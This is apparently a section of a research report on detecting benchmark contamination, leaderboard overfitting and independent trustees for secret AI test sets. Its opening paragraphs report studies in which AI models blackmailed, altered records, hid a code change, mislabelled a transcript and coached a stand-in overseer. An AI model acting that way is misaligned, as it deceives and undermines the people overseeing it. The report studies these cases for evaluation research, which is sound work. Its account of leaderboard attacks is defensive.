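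OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* similarly reports that training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI changed a model's answers to questions close to those documents. The effect disappeared on tests where the model acted as an agent.

Scenarios that developers know about are therefore weak evidence of safety in general. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models on public scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved at most 1% of the time, but some other models that looked safe on blackmail did badly in the other scenarios. In a later Anthropic study of new scenarios, leading models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person standing in for a human overseer.

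Leaked questions can raise or lower scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. If a model has memorised the answer to a leaked question about pathogens, its score overstates what it knows, which at least errs on the side of caution. If the developer has trained the model to refuse that question, the score may understate what it knows, because the model may still answer a differently worded version.

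### Marker strings

A canary string can help detect a leak as well as prevent one. An evaluator gives the model the first half of the string and asks for the rest. Nobody can work out the rest of a random string, so a correct completion shows that the string was in the training data. It does not show that the test cases were there, because people also quote canary strings in articles and code. A failure to complete the string proves little, since the model may have seen the string without memorising it, or someone may have copied the questions without it.

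Markers that look like test cases are harder to separate from the test. Opoku and Banahene mention a method called DyePack, which places randomised markers in a benchmark before its release. In an invented example, the sign-in log test's author could add ten meaningless questions, each with ten possible answers, and choose the "correct" answers at random. A model that had not seen the file would match about one. Its chance of matching six or more is about 1 in 7,000, so a model that did would almost certainly have trained on the file.

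This test needs only the model's answers, so it works on closed models. But the author has to plan it before anyone sees the file, and it fails if a developer notices the odd marker questions and deletes them. It would also miss a leak of a few real questions, because the markers would not leak with them.

### Searching the training data

A developer or outsider with access to the training data can search it for the test, usually by looking for runs of words or characters that appear in both. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Bucknall and colleagues regard the overlap between training data and test as crucial for interpreting results.

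The method is poor at finding rewordings. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* tested several developers' published filters on training items that posed the same problem as a test question in different words. No single filter removed more than 6.5%. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the duplicates of CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 0.6% of the duplicates of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

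The researchers found these duplicates by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, comparing the lists, and having a language model judge the closest pairs. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample from the earlier ones, and found duplicates of every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems. The language model missed some duplicates, so the true CodeForces share is probably higher. Converting 260 gigabytes of text took two days on eight high-end processors.

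Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to search for approximate matches instead of exact ones. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that does this in very large text collections, and lists 36 test items that the tool flagged but an exact search did not. People then had to check each one, because similar wording can be a coincidence.

Exact copies can also get past a developer's filters. *Soft Contamination* found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that Olmo 3's developers had already filtered. The developers have since fixed the error.

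Even a thorough search of the training data shows only that the questions were available to the model, not that they raised its score. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but their scores did not measurably improve as a result.

### Completion tests

Without the training data, an evaluator can test how well the model predicts the text of the test. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, did this for 31 models on GSM8K and MATH. One of their measures was perplexity:

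PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here t is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. A low perplexity means the model predicted the text well. Their other measure needs only the model's output. They cut each question and solution off at five random points and checked whether the model wrote the next five tokens exactly.

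Ordinary text can be easy to predict too, so Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT reword each benchmark three times and measured how much worse each model did on the new wording. They compared the drop on the benchmark's practice questions with the drop on its test questions. A much larger drop on the practice questions suggests the model had trained on them. A difference near zero means either that neither set leaked or that both did.

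About half of the models appeared to have trained on the practice questions, but there were fewer signs that test questions had leaked. Qwen-1.8B completed all five passages correctly for 223 practice questions from GSM8K and 67 from MATH, but for only 25 test questions from MATH. Trask and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half the models, which is fair if practice questions count as benchmark data. However, OpenAI openly trained GPT-4 on practice questions from both benchmarks, and the main objection to doing so is that it makes comparisons unfair when other developers don't do the same.

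Small changes in format can defeat the exact-completion test. Aquila2-34B's developer had disclosed that the model accidentally trained on the whole GSM8K test set, yet the model did badly on this test because it wrote "The answer is" where the original file had a row of symbols. Perplexity is less sensitive to such changes, but measuring it requires token probabilities, which many closed models do not provide. Another early method, from *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024), works even if the answer options have been shuffled, but only for multiple-choice questions.

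Another method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's questions in their original order than in random orders. If it does, the model was probably trained on the file. Opoku and Banahene recommend this test, developed by Oren and colleagues, to anyone who wants positive proof of a leak, because its false alarm rate is known. But it also requires token probabilities, and it can't detect a leak if the questions leaked one at a time.

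Later training can make a leak harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers contaminated models through fine-tuning, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. After at most 156 steps of this training, every detection method they tried had become less accurate on every benchmark, while the inflated scores remained. Developers of reasoning models commonly use this kind of training for many more steps, so a contaminated model could pass these tests even if no one tried to hide the leak.

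Raising a model's temperature, which makes its output more random, may also help detect a leak. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, scores roughly halved for models trained on 10 or fewer copies of the test, but fell by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. Scores fell most on long solutions, since one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized answer. Nobody knows whether this method would work on a large model that can partly solve the problems as well as remember them.

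### Comparing original and reworded questions

An evaluator can also ask each question in its original wording and in a new one. If the model does better on the original questions, it may have memorised them. This test works on any model that returns answers, but it measures only the benefit of knowing the exact wording.

That benefit may be a small part of the total. In the experiment by Opoku and Banahene, scores on leaked questions rose by 25 points in the original wording and by 19 points in rewordings the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings would reveal only the difference of about six points and miss an estimated 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, rewording removed the whole effect. The results probably differ because Schaeffer's models could hardly do mathematics, while a model that understands a question can recognise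 it in other words.

New wording can also lower the score of a model that has never seen the test. Opoku and Banahene cite a reanalysis in which such models scored about 21 points lower on rewordings of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. To correct for this, they measured the effect of rewording on private control questions they had written. They then audited five open models and found no sign of a leak. But their rule for declaring a leak is cautious, and it detected an artificial ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits, so the result does not rule out a sizeable leak.

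### Comparing public and secret scores

If a benchmark has both public and secret cases, the evaluator can compare a model's scores on the two. Suppose a model gets 59% on 500 public cases and 50% on 200 secret ones. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.59 × 0.41 / 500 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 points. The gap of nine points is about 2.2 standard errors. If the two sets were equally hard and nothing had leaked, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time.

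The size of the leak remains very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 17 points. If p is 50% and m is 95%, as in the earlier example, a gap in that range means that between 2% and 38% of the public cases leaked. The test can also easily miss a real leak. With these numbers of cases, it would detect a true gap of nine points at the usual 5% threshold only about 58% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the evaluator would need about 450 secret cases.

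An evaluator who checks many models will also get false alarms. Among 20 clean models with independent results, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will show a gap this large in the suspicious direction.

A real gap can have causes other than a leak. The secret cases may be harder or require a different mix of skills. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how developers respond to benchmarks, treats this mismatch as separate from the extra noise of a small secret set. The developer may have practised on similar questions, or picked the version of its model that scored best on the public cases. The evaluator may have adjusted prompts using the public cases. One set's answer key may also have more mistakes than the other's.

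Comparing results across models can help separate these causes. If the secret cases are harder, most models should score lower on them, including models trained before the public cases came out. If only one developer's models score lower, a leak or targeted practice is more likely. Assigning cases to the two sets at random prevents systematic differences in difficulty, though the sets can still differ by chance.

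The absence of a gap also does not prove that nothing leaked. In the MuSR experiment, training on half the benchmark raised scores on both halves equally, so comparing the two halves would not have shown the leak. A separately written test of the same skill is more likely to reveal this kind of inflation.

The comparison also assumes that the secret cases are still secret. If the same share of both sets has leaked, the gap disappears. When Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to closed models through the developers' interfaces, they held back a small number of finished problems so that a later gap between scores on the sent and unsent problems could reveal a leak.

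## How released scores reveal a hidden test set

A test can lose its value even if nobody outside the trustee sees a case, because the developer learns something about the answers from each score. Suppose a secret test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits the same model twice, changing only its answer to question 412. If the score rises from 50.0% to 50.1%, the developer knows the right answer to that question. With about 1,000 more submissions, the developer could work out the whole answer key.

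Few developers would do anything so crude, but many train several versions of a model, test them all and release the one with the highest score. That version may be better than the others, or it may just have been lucky on these 1,000 questions. If the developer builds its next versions from the winner and repeats the process, the model gradually fits these questions better than others of the same kind. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting. It puts no test questions into the training data, so data searches and completion tests would not find it.

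### Choosing the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model, each of which would answer 50% of all questions of this kind correctly. On a random set of 1,000 questions, the standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of 27 independent scores, however, lies on average about 2.0 standard errors above the true rate, so the expected gain is 2.0 × 1.6, or about 3.2 points. The developer would publish about 53.2% for a model that is no better than the other 26. On fresh questions, its expected score would be 50% again.

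The gain rises slowly with the number of versions and quickly as the test gets smaller. For equally good, independent versions with a true rate of 50%, the expected gains in points are:

| Versions tested | 100 cases | 200 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 4.0 |

Real versions gain less, because they share most of their training and tend to get the same questions right. If the correlation between any two versions' scores is ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Two versions that are both right or both wrong on 87.5% of the questions have a correlation of 0.75 at this success rate. The best of 27 such versions would gain 1.6 points rather than 3.2.

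Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true rates of 27 independent versions had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same as the noise, the winner would score about 4.5 points above the average version. It would keep about half of that lead on new questions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case involving Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging "billions of dollars of investment" by these ratings.

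In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions at once and did not have to publish the results. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard in the first three months of 2025. Academic laboratories had no private versions.

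To see how much a second try could help, the researchers entered the same model twice without telling the operators. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so the difference is noise, but a developer that can discard the lower rating benefits from it. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, which may partly reflect a real difference. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which made both models and competes on the leaderboard.

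Private testing also gives companies more data. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some of this data helps predict later questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. Its win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts, but its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. They also found that the operators had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters without announcing it, although the official list named only 47 retired models. This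 can distort rankings when the kinds of prompts change over time.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately, as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. LMArena also objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is not the Arena itself.

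The sharpest disagreement is about the size of the selection effect. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues report an effect of about 100 points for 10 versions in a summary and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena replied that the simulation it had seen drew ratings from bell curves with arbitrarily chosen widths. Its own simulation, which started from real Arena data, showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, adds that finding a truly better version is part of what a benchmark is for.

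LMArena's best argument is that new votes on new prompts remove the luck from a rating. It promised to mark a released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if more than 10 versions had been in private testing at once. This is a good remedy for the Arena, but a library with fixed cases cannot copy it directly, because rerunning the winner on the same cases would leave most of the luck in its score. The trustee would need to hold back some cases that played no part in choosing the winner.

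### The Ladder

Picking the highest score is a fairly weak way to exploit a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a stronger one that works on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. Participants can see the test questions but not the answers. They submit their answers, and the public leaderboard shows their score on one part of the test. The other part decides the final ranking.

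An attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers and keeps the ones that score at least 50%. The attacker then answers each question with the majority answer from the kept lists. On average, the kept lists are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. On 1,000 questions, the best of 1,000 random lists would score about 55%, but the vote would score about 71%. Both would score about 50% on new questions. The attacker only needs to control the answer to each question, not understand it. The attack would not work on open-ended questions, since nearly all random answers would be wrong.

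Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what each submission can reveal:

1. The trustee records the best score so far and chooses a margin, for example two points.
2. When a new submission arrives, the trustee scores it privately.
3. If the new score beats the old best by more than the margin, the trustee rounds it to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes it.
4. Otherwise the trustee repeats the old score.

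If the best score so far is 50%, a developer whose next version gets 51.3% will still see 50%. If that version gets 52.7% instead, the developer will see 52%. With a two-point margin, the published score can rise only about 50 times, and developers learn from every other submission only that it did not improve enough.

The guarantee concerns the gap between the published score and the true rate of the best version so far. With k submissions and n cases, a suitable margin keeps this gap, with high probability, below a constant times

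(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

however cleverly the developer chooses its submissions. With exact scores, the voting attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n), which is much faster in k. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log k / n), even if the developer fixes all its submissions in advance. This is the size of the best-of-many effect, so the Ladder can stop the voting attack but not the gain from picking the luckiest of 27 versions.

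The proof gives only a weak guarantee for a library of ordinary size. By its formula, a trustee would need more than 300,000 cases to be 95% confident of staying within five points after 1,000 submissions. The method did much better in experiments. Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 answers, using a version of the Ladder that sets the margin with a statistical test. The attack badly inflated Kaggle's usual scores, while the Ladder's bias stayed about as small as chance alone would produce. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo competition, and the top ten hardly changed.

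*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the method that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the method, so that halving the guaranteed error takes about 5.7 times as many cases instead of eight times as many.

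### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, compare scores on two sets of cases from the same source. The developer has one set, and the trustee keeps the other secret. In a library, the first could be the published samples. Their method, Thresholdout, has these steps:

1. The trustee scores the model on both sets.
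2. It compares the gap between the scores with a threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
3. If the gap is smaller, the trustee returns the public score, which the developer could have worked out for itself.
4. If the gap is larger, the trustee returns the secret score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the trustee stops answering.

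With a threshold of about four points, the trustee would report 62% for a model that scores 62% on the public cases and 60% on the secret ones. For a model that scores 70% and 58%, the trustee might report 57.6%, which is the secret score with noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member, in this case any one test case. No single case has much influence on the trustee's answers, so the developer cannot use those answers to fit its model closely to particular cases.

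Let m be the number of queries, B the budget for large gaps, τ the error allowed and β the accepted chance of failure. Then the number of secret cases needed is of the order of

(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

The number of queries can therefore grow exponentially with the number of cases, as long as few queries reveal a large gap. However, the constants in the proof are so large that 1,000 queries, with a budget of 10, an error of five points and a 5% chance of failure, would require about 70 million cases.

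Contamination causes a more practical problem. If the published samples have leaked into training data, almost every model's public score will be too high, and the budget will soon run out. The proof also works with any other estimate in place of the public score, so a developer could instead submit a prediction of the model's secret score.

SparseValidate, a simpler method from the same paper, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's score reaches a given threshold. It stops after a set number of yeses. With 100 questions and at most three yeses, there are 166,751 possible sequences of answers, so the developer learns little. For a test of 1,000 cases, this implies at least a 95% chance that every answer is correct for models whose true score is more than about ten points from the threshold. That margin is wide, but a library of realistic size could use the guarantee.

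### How much overfitting happens in practice

Real competitions have mostly shown far less overfitting than these worst cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the best submissions. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the leading public scores were only about one point too high.

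The exceptions had unusual tests. One had only 90 public cases, and another had about 4,000 cases that were recordings from just seven people. In a third, the organisers had not split the cases at random.

Results in image recognition are similar. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a replication of ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Models ranked in nearly the same order on the replication's new images as on the original ones.

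One counterexample is a contest on Higgs boson data, described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), in which the leader on the public ranking fell to eighth in the final one. That team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows several competitions with large gaps between public and final scores, but they were chosen for that reason, so they do not show how common the problem is.

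Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why overfitting is often mild. A participant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rules. Kaggle also limits how often participants can submit, and the most popular competitions in the study by Roelofs and colleagues had thousands to hundreds of thousands of public cases. Kaggle's record is therefore evidence that limited access to a large test is fairly safe, but it is weaker evidence about frequent access to a small one. By contrast, the organisers of ARC-AGI had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, according to Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

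Hardt has since written a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which argues that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must accept that benchmarks have "in some sense, worked". In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* reported that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Agenda Bookshop's description of the book says he sees rankings rather than scores as their main scientific product. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but it helps less with a safety test, which may need to show whether a model stays below a fixed level of dangerous ability. An error of a few points could change that result even if it hardly affected the ranking.

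### Rules for a library

The most useful rule is a query budget, a limit on how many scores a developer can get from one set of cases. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena let each developer test at most three versions at a time. If a library allowed three versions per release and the true rate were 50%, the expected gain would be at most about 1.3 points on 1,000 cases but about 3 points on 200, so a smaller test needs a smaller budget. Results by category should count toward the budget too, because 20 category scores reveal much more than one total.

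The budget has to apply to each organisation rather than each account. The organisers of ToothFairy2, a medical imaging competition, counted only each team's latest entry. Cioppa and colleagues report that the organisers then found several accounts with identical scores across many test cases, concluded that one group probably ran them, and removed the duplicates.

Rounding scores gives limited protection. Blum and Hardt's attack still works if the rounding error is no larger than 1/√n, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 cases. Rounding to the nearest whole percent would hide the answer to question 412 most of the time, but it would not stop a patient attacker. The Ladder's margin gives more protection because it controls how often the developer learns anything new.

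Delayed feedback prevents the developer from using one score to design the next submission. If it has to fix all k versions before it sees any scores, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

For 27 versions and 1,000 cases, this guarantees at least a 95% chance that every score is within 5.9 points of its true value. For a single version, the margin is 4.3 points. The delay is a drawback when safety staff need quick results to correct a problem. The trustee could give them a separate practice set, whose scores nobody would publish as evidence.

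Delay doesn't stop a developer from publishing only its best result. To prevent that, the developer has to name one frozen version before it sees a score, and the trustee has to publish the result whatever it is. Cruz and Aji include this commitment in their proposal for a sealed one-off exam. A library in continuous use could apply the same rule to each model release. Even then, a developer that releases five models a year gets five scores from the same cases, and can learn from each score before it builds the next model.

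If developers need to compare many versions, the trustee can divide the secret cases in two. Developers choose a version using one half, and the trustee publishes that version's score on the other. With 500 cases in each half, the standard error of the published score rises from 1.6 to 2.2 points, but the score no longer includes the gain from picking the best of 27 versions. The second half gives unbiased scores only while those scores do not guide later choices, so it also needs a query budget. Publishing the number of versions tested alongside each score would let readers estimate how much of the score could be luck.

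## What an independent trustee would do

Somebody has to count the queries made against a query budget and keep the held-back test cases. Developers benefit from extra queries and higher scores, and many evaluators depend on developers for access, so several proposals give this work to an independent body. The proposals differ in what that body would hold, who would pay for it and who would run the tests.

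### Authorities, escrows and exam boards

McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, call for "evaluation authorities", independent organisations that run tests as a service and look after the test data. An authority would collect and store the data, make it available for tests while guarding it against misuse, and keep it up to date. It would also control how it releases scores, so that nobody could work out the data from them. McGregor and Hostetler cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical goods since 1894, as a precedent. They think independence matters even more in AI, because a leaked AI test is much easier to cheat on than a well-designed car crash test.

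McGregor and Hostetler see machine learning competitions as forerunners of these authorities. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, teams built software to recognise manipulated videos, and Facebook awarded prizes based on how well it did on videos from real users. The team that led on videos Facebook had made scored about 83% on those and 57% on the users' videos, and fell to 905th place. The winner had been fourth on Facebook's videos and scored about 65% on the users' videos. Since the two sets contained different kinds of video, the example is better evidence for collecting tests independently than for keeping them secret.

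An evaluation escrow would hold an evaluator's secret tests and a copy of a developer's model only briefly. The idea came up in discussion of Hashmarks, a cryptographic scheme for hiding a test's answers, and resembles companies that hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete. The escrow would run the tests on its own secure computers, report the result, delete the tests and the model, and prove to each side that it had done so. Deletion is difficult to prove because deleting one copy does not show that nobody made another. Without proof, both sides would have to rely on strict confidentiality agreements.

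Software for this kind of test already exists. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source platform on which a trusted third party can load a model and a private test onto one machine. Both owners must agree to the run. In a trial with a small version of Meta's Llama 2, each case took about 0.053 seconds, so all 5,153 cases would take about four and a half minutes. Today's leading models are much larger, but the main obstacle is that their developers do not want to send anyone the weights. Under one suggested compromise, the model stays in the developer's data centre, where an inspector from the escrow sets up the run and afterwards makes sure that no tests or logs remain.

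Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, would divide the work among many people. On their platform, PeerBench, contributors write tests, run them on registered models and report the scores. At least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2, and a central server keeps the records and publishes the rankings. In the full design, contributors and reviewers put down a deposit, which they lose if they submit malicious tests or persistently disagree with the consensus. The weight of a test in a model's overall score is

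w = max{0, 0.7q + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100)}

where q is the test's average rating and ρ is its contributor's reputation. A top-rated test from someone with no reputation gets a weight of 1.4. A test rated zero still gets 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200 or more.

This system has two weaknesses. First, reviewers gain standing when their ratings match the consensus, and they can see one another's ratings, so a careless reviewer could do well by copying. Second, the design principles call for a sealed environment, but models in the prototype stay with their developers, who receive the questions. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt could enter the training data of that developer's next model. PeerBench limits the damage by giving each model each test only once and retiring tests regularly.

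They propose an exam board with rotating members from several institutions, so that people can trust the secret questions. A neutral organisation such as NIST or MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, could host the service.

A fourth proposal concerns evaluators more than test cases. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Their access rules protect the developer's secrets rather than the evaluator's. However, they explain in detail how to pay an evaluator without letting the developer choose it, a problem a trustee would also face.

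| Proposal | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it holds | Who runs the test | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation authority | Left open; in one example, a developer hires it | A developer or member companies, in the examples given | Test data | The authority | Scores, in a form that does not reveal the data |
| Evaluation escrow | Evaluator and developer together | Left open | Tests and model, until the run is over | The escrow | The result |
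| PeerBench | A board from several institutions | Submission fees and public money | Tests, answers and records, some of them with contributors | Contributors, in the prototype | Rankings, topic summaries and retired tests |
| Independent verification organisation | A fund administrator assigns it from a list of licensed bodies | Companies, through a compulsory fund | Confidential information from the developer | The verification organisation | A public statement with the result and its limits |

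An evaluation authority both holds the data and runs the test, so fewer people see the cases, but nobody outside the authority is in a position to notice a mistake. Truong, Wang and colleagues see a conflict of interest when a private body both creates and runs a benchmark, especially if it also sells access or advice (*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*). A trustee that only holds the cases and lets approved evaluators run them on its computers would avoid some of this conflict, but it would need more staff and more rules.

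### What the law of trusts adds

In law, a trustee controls property for the benefit of somebody else, who can take the trustee to court for treating the property as its own. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, applies this idea to data. In a data trust, people or groups pool their data, appoint an independent trustee to manage it, and set the terms of use. The trustee negotiates with those who want the data and has a legal duty to act in the members' interests. The trust also has safeguards in case somebody breaks the terms.

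The proposals for secret tests do not use the word "trustee", but three of a trustee's usual duties fit the job well.

Loyalty means that a trustee may not use its position to profit or to favour an outsider. A trustee of test cases could not own shares in a developer or sell it advice on passing the test. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar verification organisations from selling advisory services to the companies they evaluate.

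Care means managing the property competently. For test cases, this would include computer security, checks on staff, and a limit on how often the trustee sends out each case. The trustee should also check the answers, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in most of the difficult tasks it reviewed.

The duty to account means keeping records and showing them to the beneficiaries. A contributor should be able to find out who used its cases, when and under what terms. The records would identify each case by number, so contributors could inspect them without seeing one another's questions.

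It is less clear to whom the trustee would owe these duties. In a data trust, the beneficiaries are the members who supplied the data. But the contributors to a shared evaluation library can include AI companies, whose models the trustee's cases will test. If such a company were a beneficiary, it could argue that the trustee should protect its interests. It would be safer to bind the trustee to a purpose, such as keeping the tests valid, as charity trustees are bound to the charity's purpose. Contributors would then have rights under a contract rather than as beneficiaries.

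An organisation does not take on all these duties just by calling itself a trustee, so its founding documents have to spell them out. An author can transfer the copyright in a test question, but copyright doesn't stop anyone from learning the answer, so keeping test cases secret requires confidentiality agreements with everyone who sees them.

### Deposit and sensitivity grade

Suppose the university group from the first example deposits its 100 secret sign-in logs, including the one about "mwright", with a trustee. The procedure here is invented, but it combines steps from several of the proposals.

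The engineer who wrote the cases uploads them with their answers and scoring rules. The trustee computes a hash of the files, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. The engineer keeps the hash and can later use it to show whether the trustee changed a case. PeerBench has a similar step, which stops contributors from swapping questions after they have seen how a model did. If the trustee plans to publish the hash, it should add a long random string to the files before hashing them, so that outsiders cannot use the hash to check guesses about the contents.

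The group also lists everyone who has seen the cases and every tool it used to write them. If the engineer had pasted the "mwright" log into a chatbot to check the wording, the trustee would record this as an exposure to that chatbot's developer and might accept the case only for testing other developers' models. The deposit agreement states who may use the cases, for what purpose and until when. Any copies the group keeps could leak, so the trustee might ask it to delete them or keep only an encrypted backup.

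Next the trustee gives each case a sensitivity grade. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a starting point. The proposal covers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with similar institutes abroad, and depends on two questions:

- Does the information include sensitive or proprietary research?
- Could a leak advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

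If both answers are no, the institutes share the information by default. If either answer is yes, they hold it back, though they might share it with a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they decide case by case. Under this framework, evaluation standards and software go to every institute in the network, while model weights do not. Detailed evaluation methods, including the tasks, fall in between because they would help other institutes run tests, but a leak could show malicious users how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities.

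Besides Thurnherr's two questions, a trustee would need to ask whether a developer that saw the case could use it to raise its score. The sign-in log contains nothing proprietary or dangerous, so a trustee who asked only Thurnherr's questions would favour sharing it. But every institute that receives a copy could leak it to a developer.

The trustee should also grade the question separately from the answer. A question about making a pathogen spread more easily can be dangerous even without its answer, because it may describe a method that a reader had not thought of. For the sign-in log and the pathogen question, the access rules might be:

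| Material | Evaluator | Developer's safety staff | Developer's training staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign-in log in use | Named users | No | No | No |
| Pathogen question in use | Named users with security clearance | Only if they need it to fix a dangerous fault | No | No |
| Retired sign-in log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retired pathogen question | Named users with security clearance | Only if they need it to fix a dangerous fault | No | No |

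If a developer's safety staff see a pathogen question in order to fix a fault, the trustee can no longer use that question to score the developer's models.

### The access decision and the contract

A government institute now asks to use the logs on a new model. Kalkar and colleagues would have every evaluator write a plan before testing begins, stating the question to be answered, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed. They intend the plan to justify access to a developer's information, but a trustee could require one for access to test cases. The trustee could also apply a standard they cite from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to show that the access they want is necessary and proportionate.

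In this example, the institute needs the score but not the logs, so the trustee can let it start the run and receive the total without opening any case. If the scoring needs human judgement, the trustee checks the security arrangements and financial interests of named users before giving them access. Two people who each read 20 replies alongside the questions would create 40 exposures, compared with 200 if both read all 100. These readers would work in a controlled environment that restricts copying, like the "data vaults" that Kalkar and colleagues suggest for developers' secrets.

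The developer signs a separate contract. If the model has to stay on its computers, the contract would include at least these terms:

- The developer keeps no prompts, replies or logs after the run, including in backups, debugging tools and systems that monitor for misuse.
- It does not use the cases, or reworded versions of them, for training.
- Staff who handle the test do not choose or write training data, and do not discuss the cases with colleagues who do.
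- The trustee may inspect the relevant logs and settings.
- The developer reports any breach within a fixed number of days.

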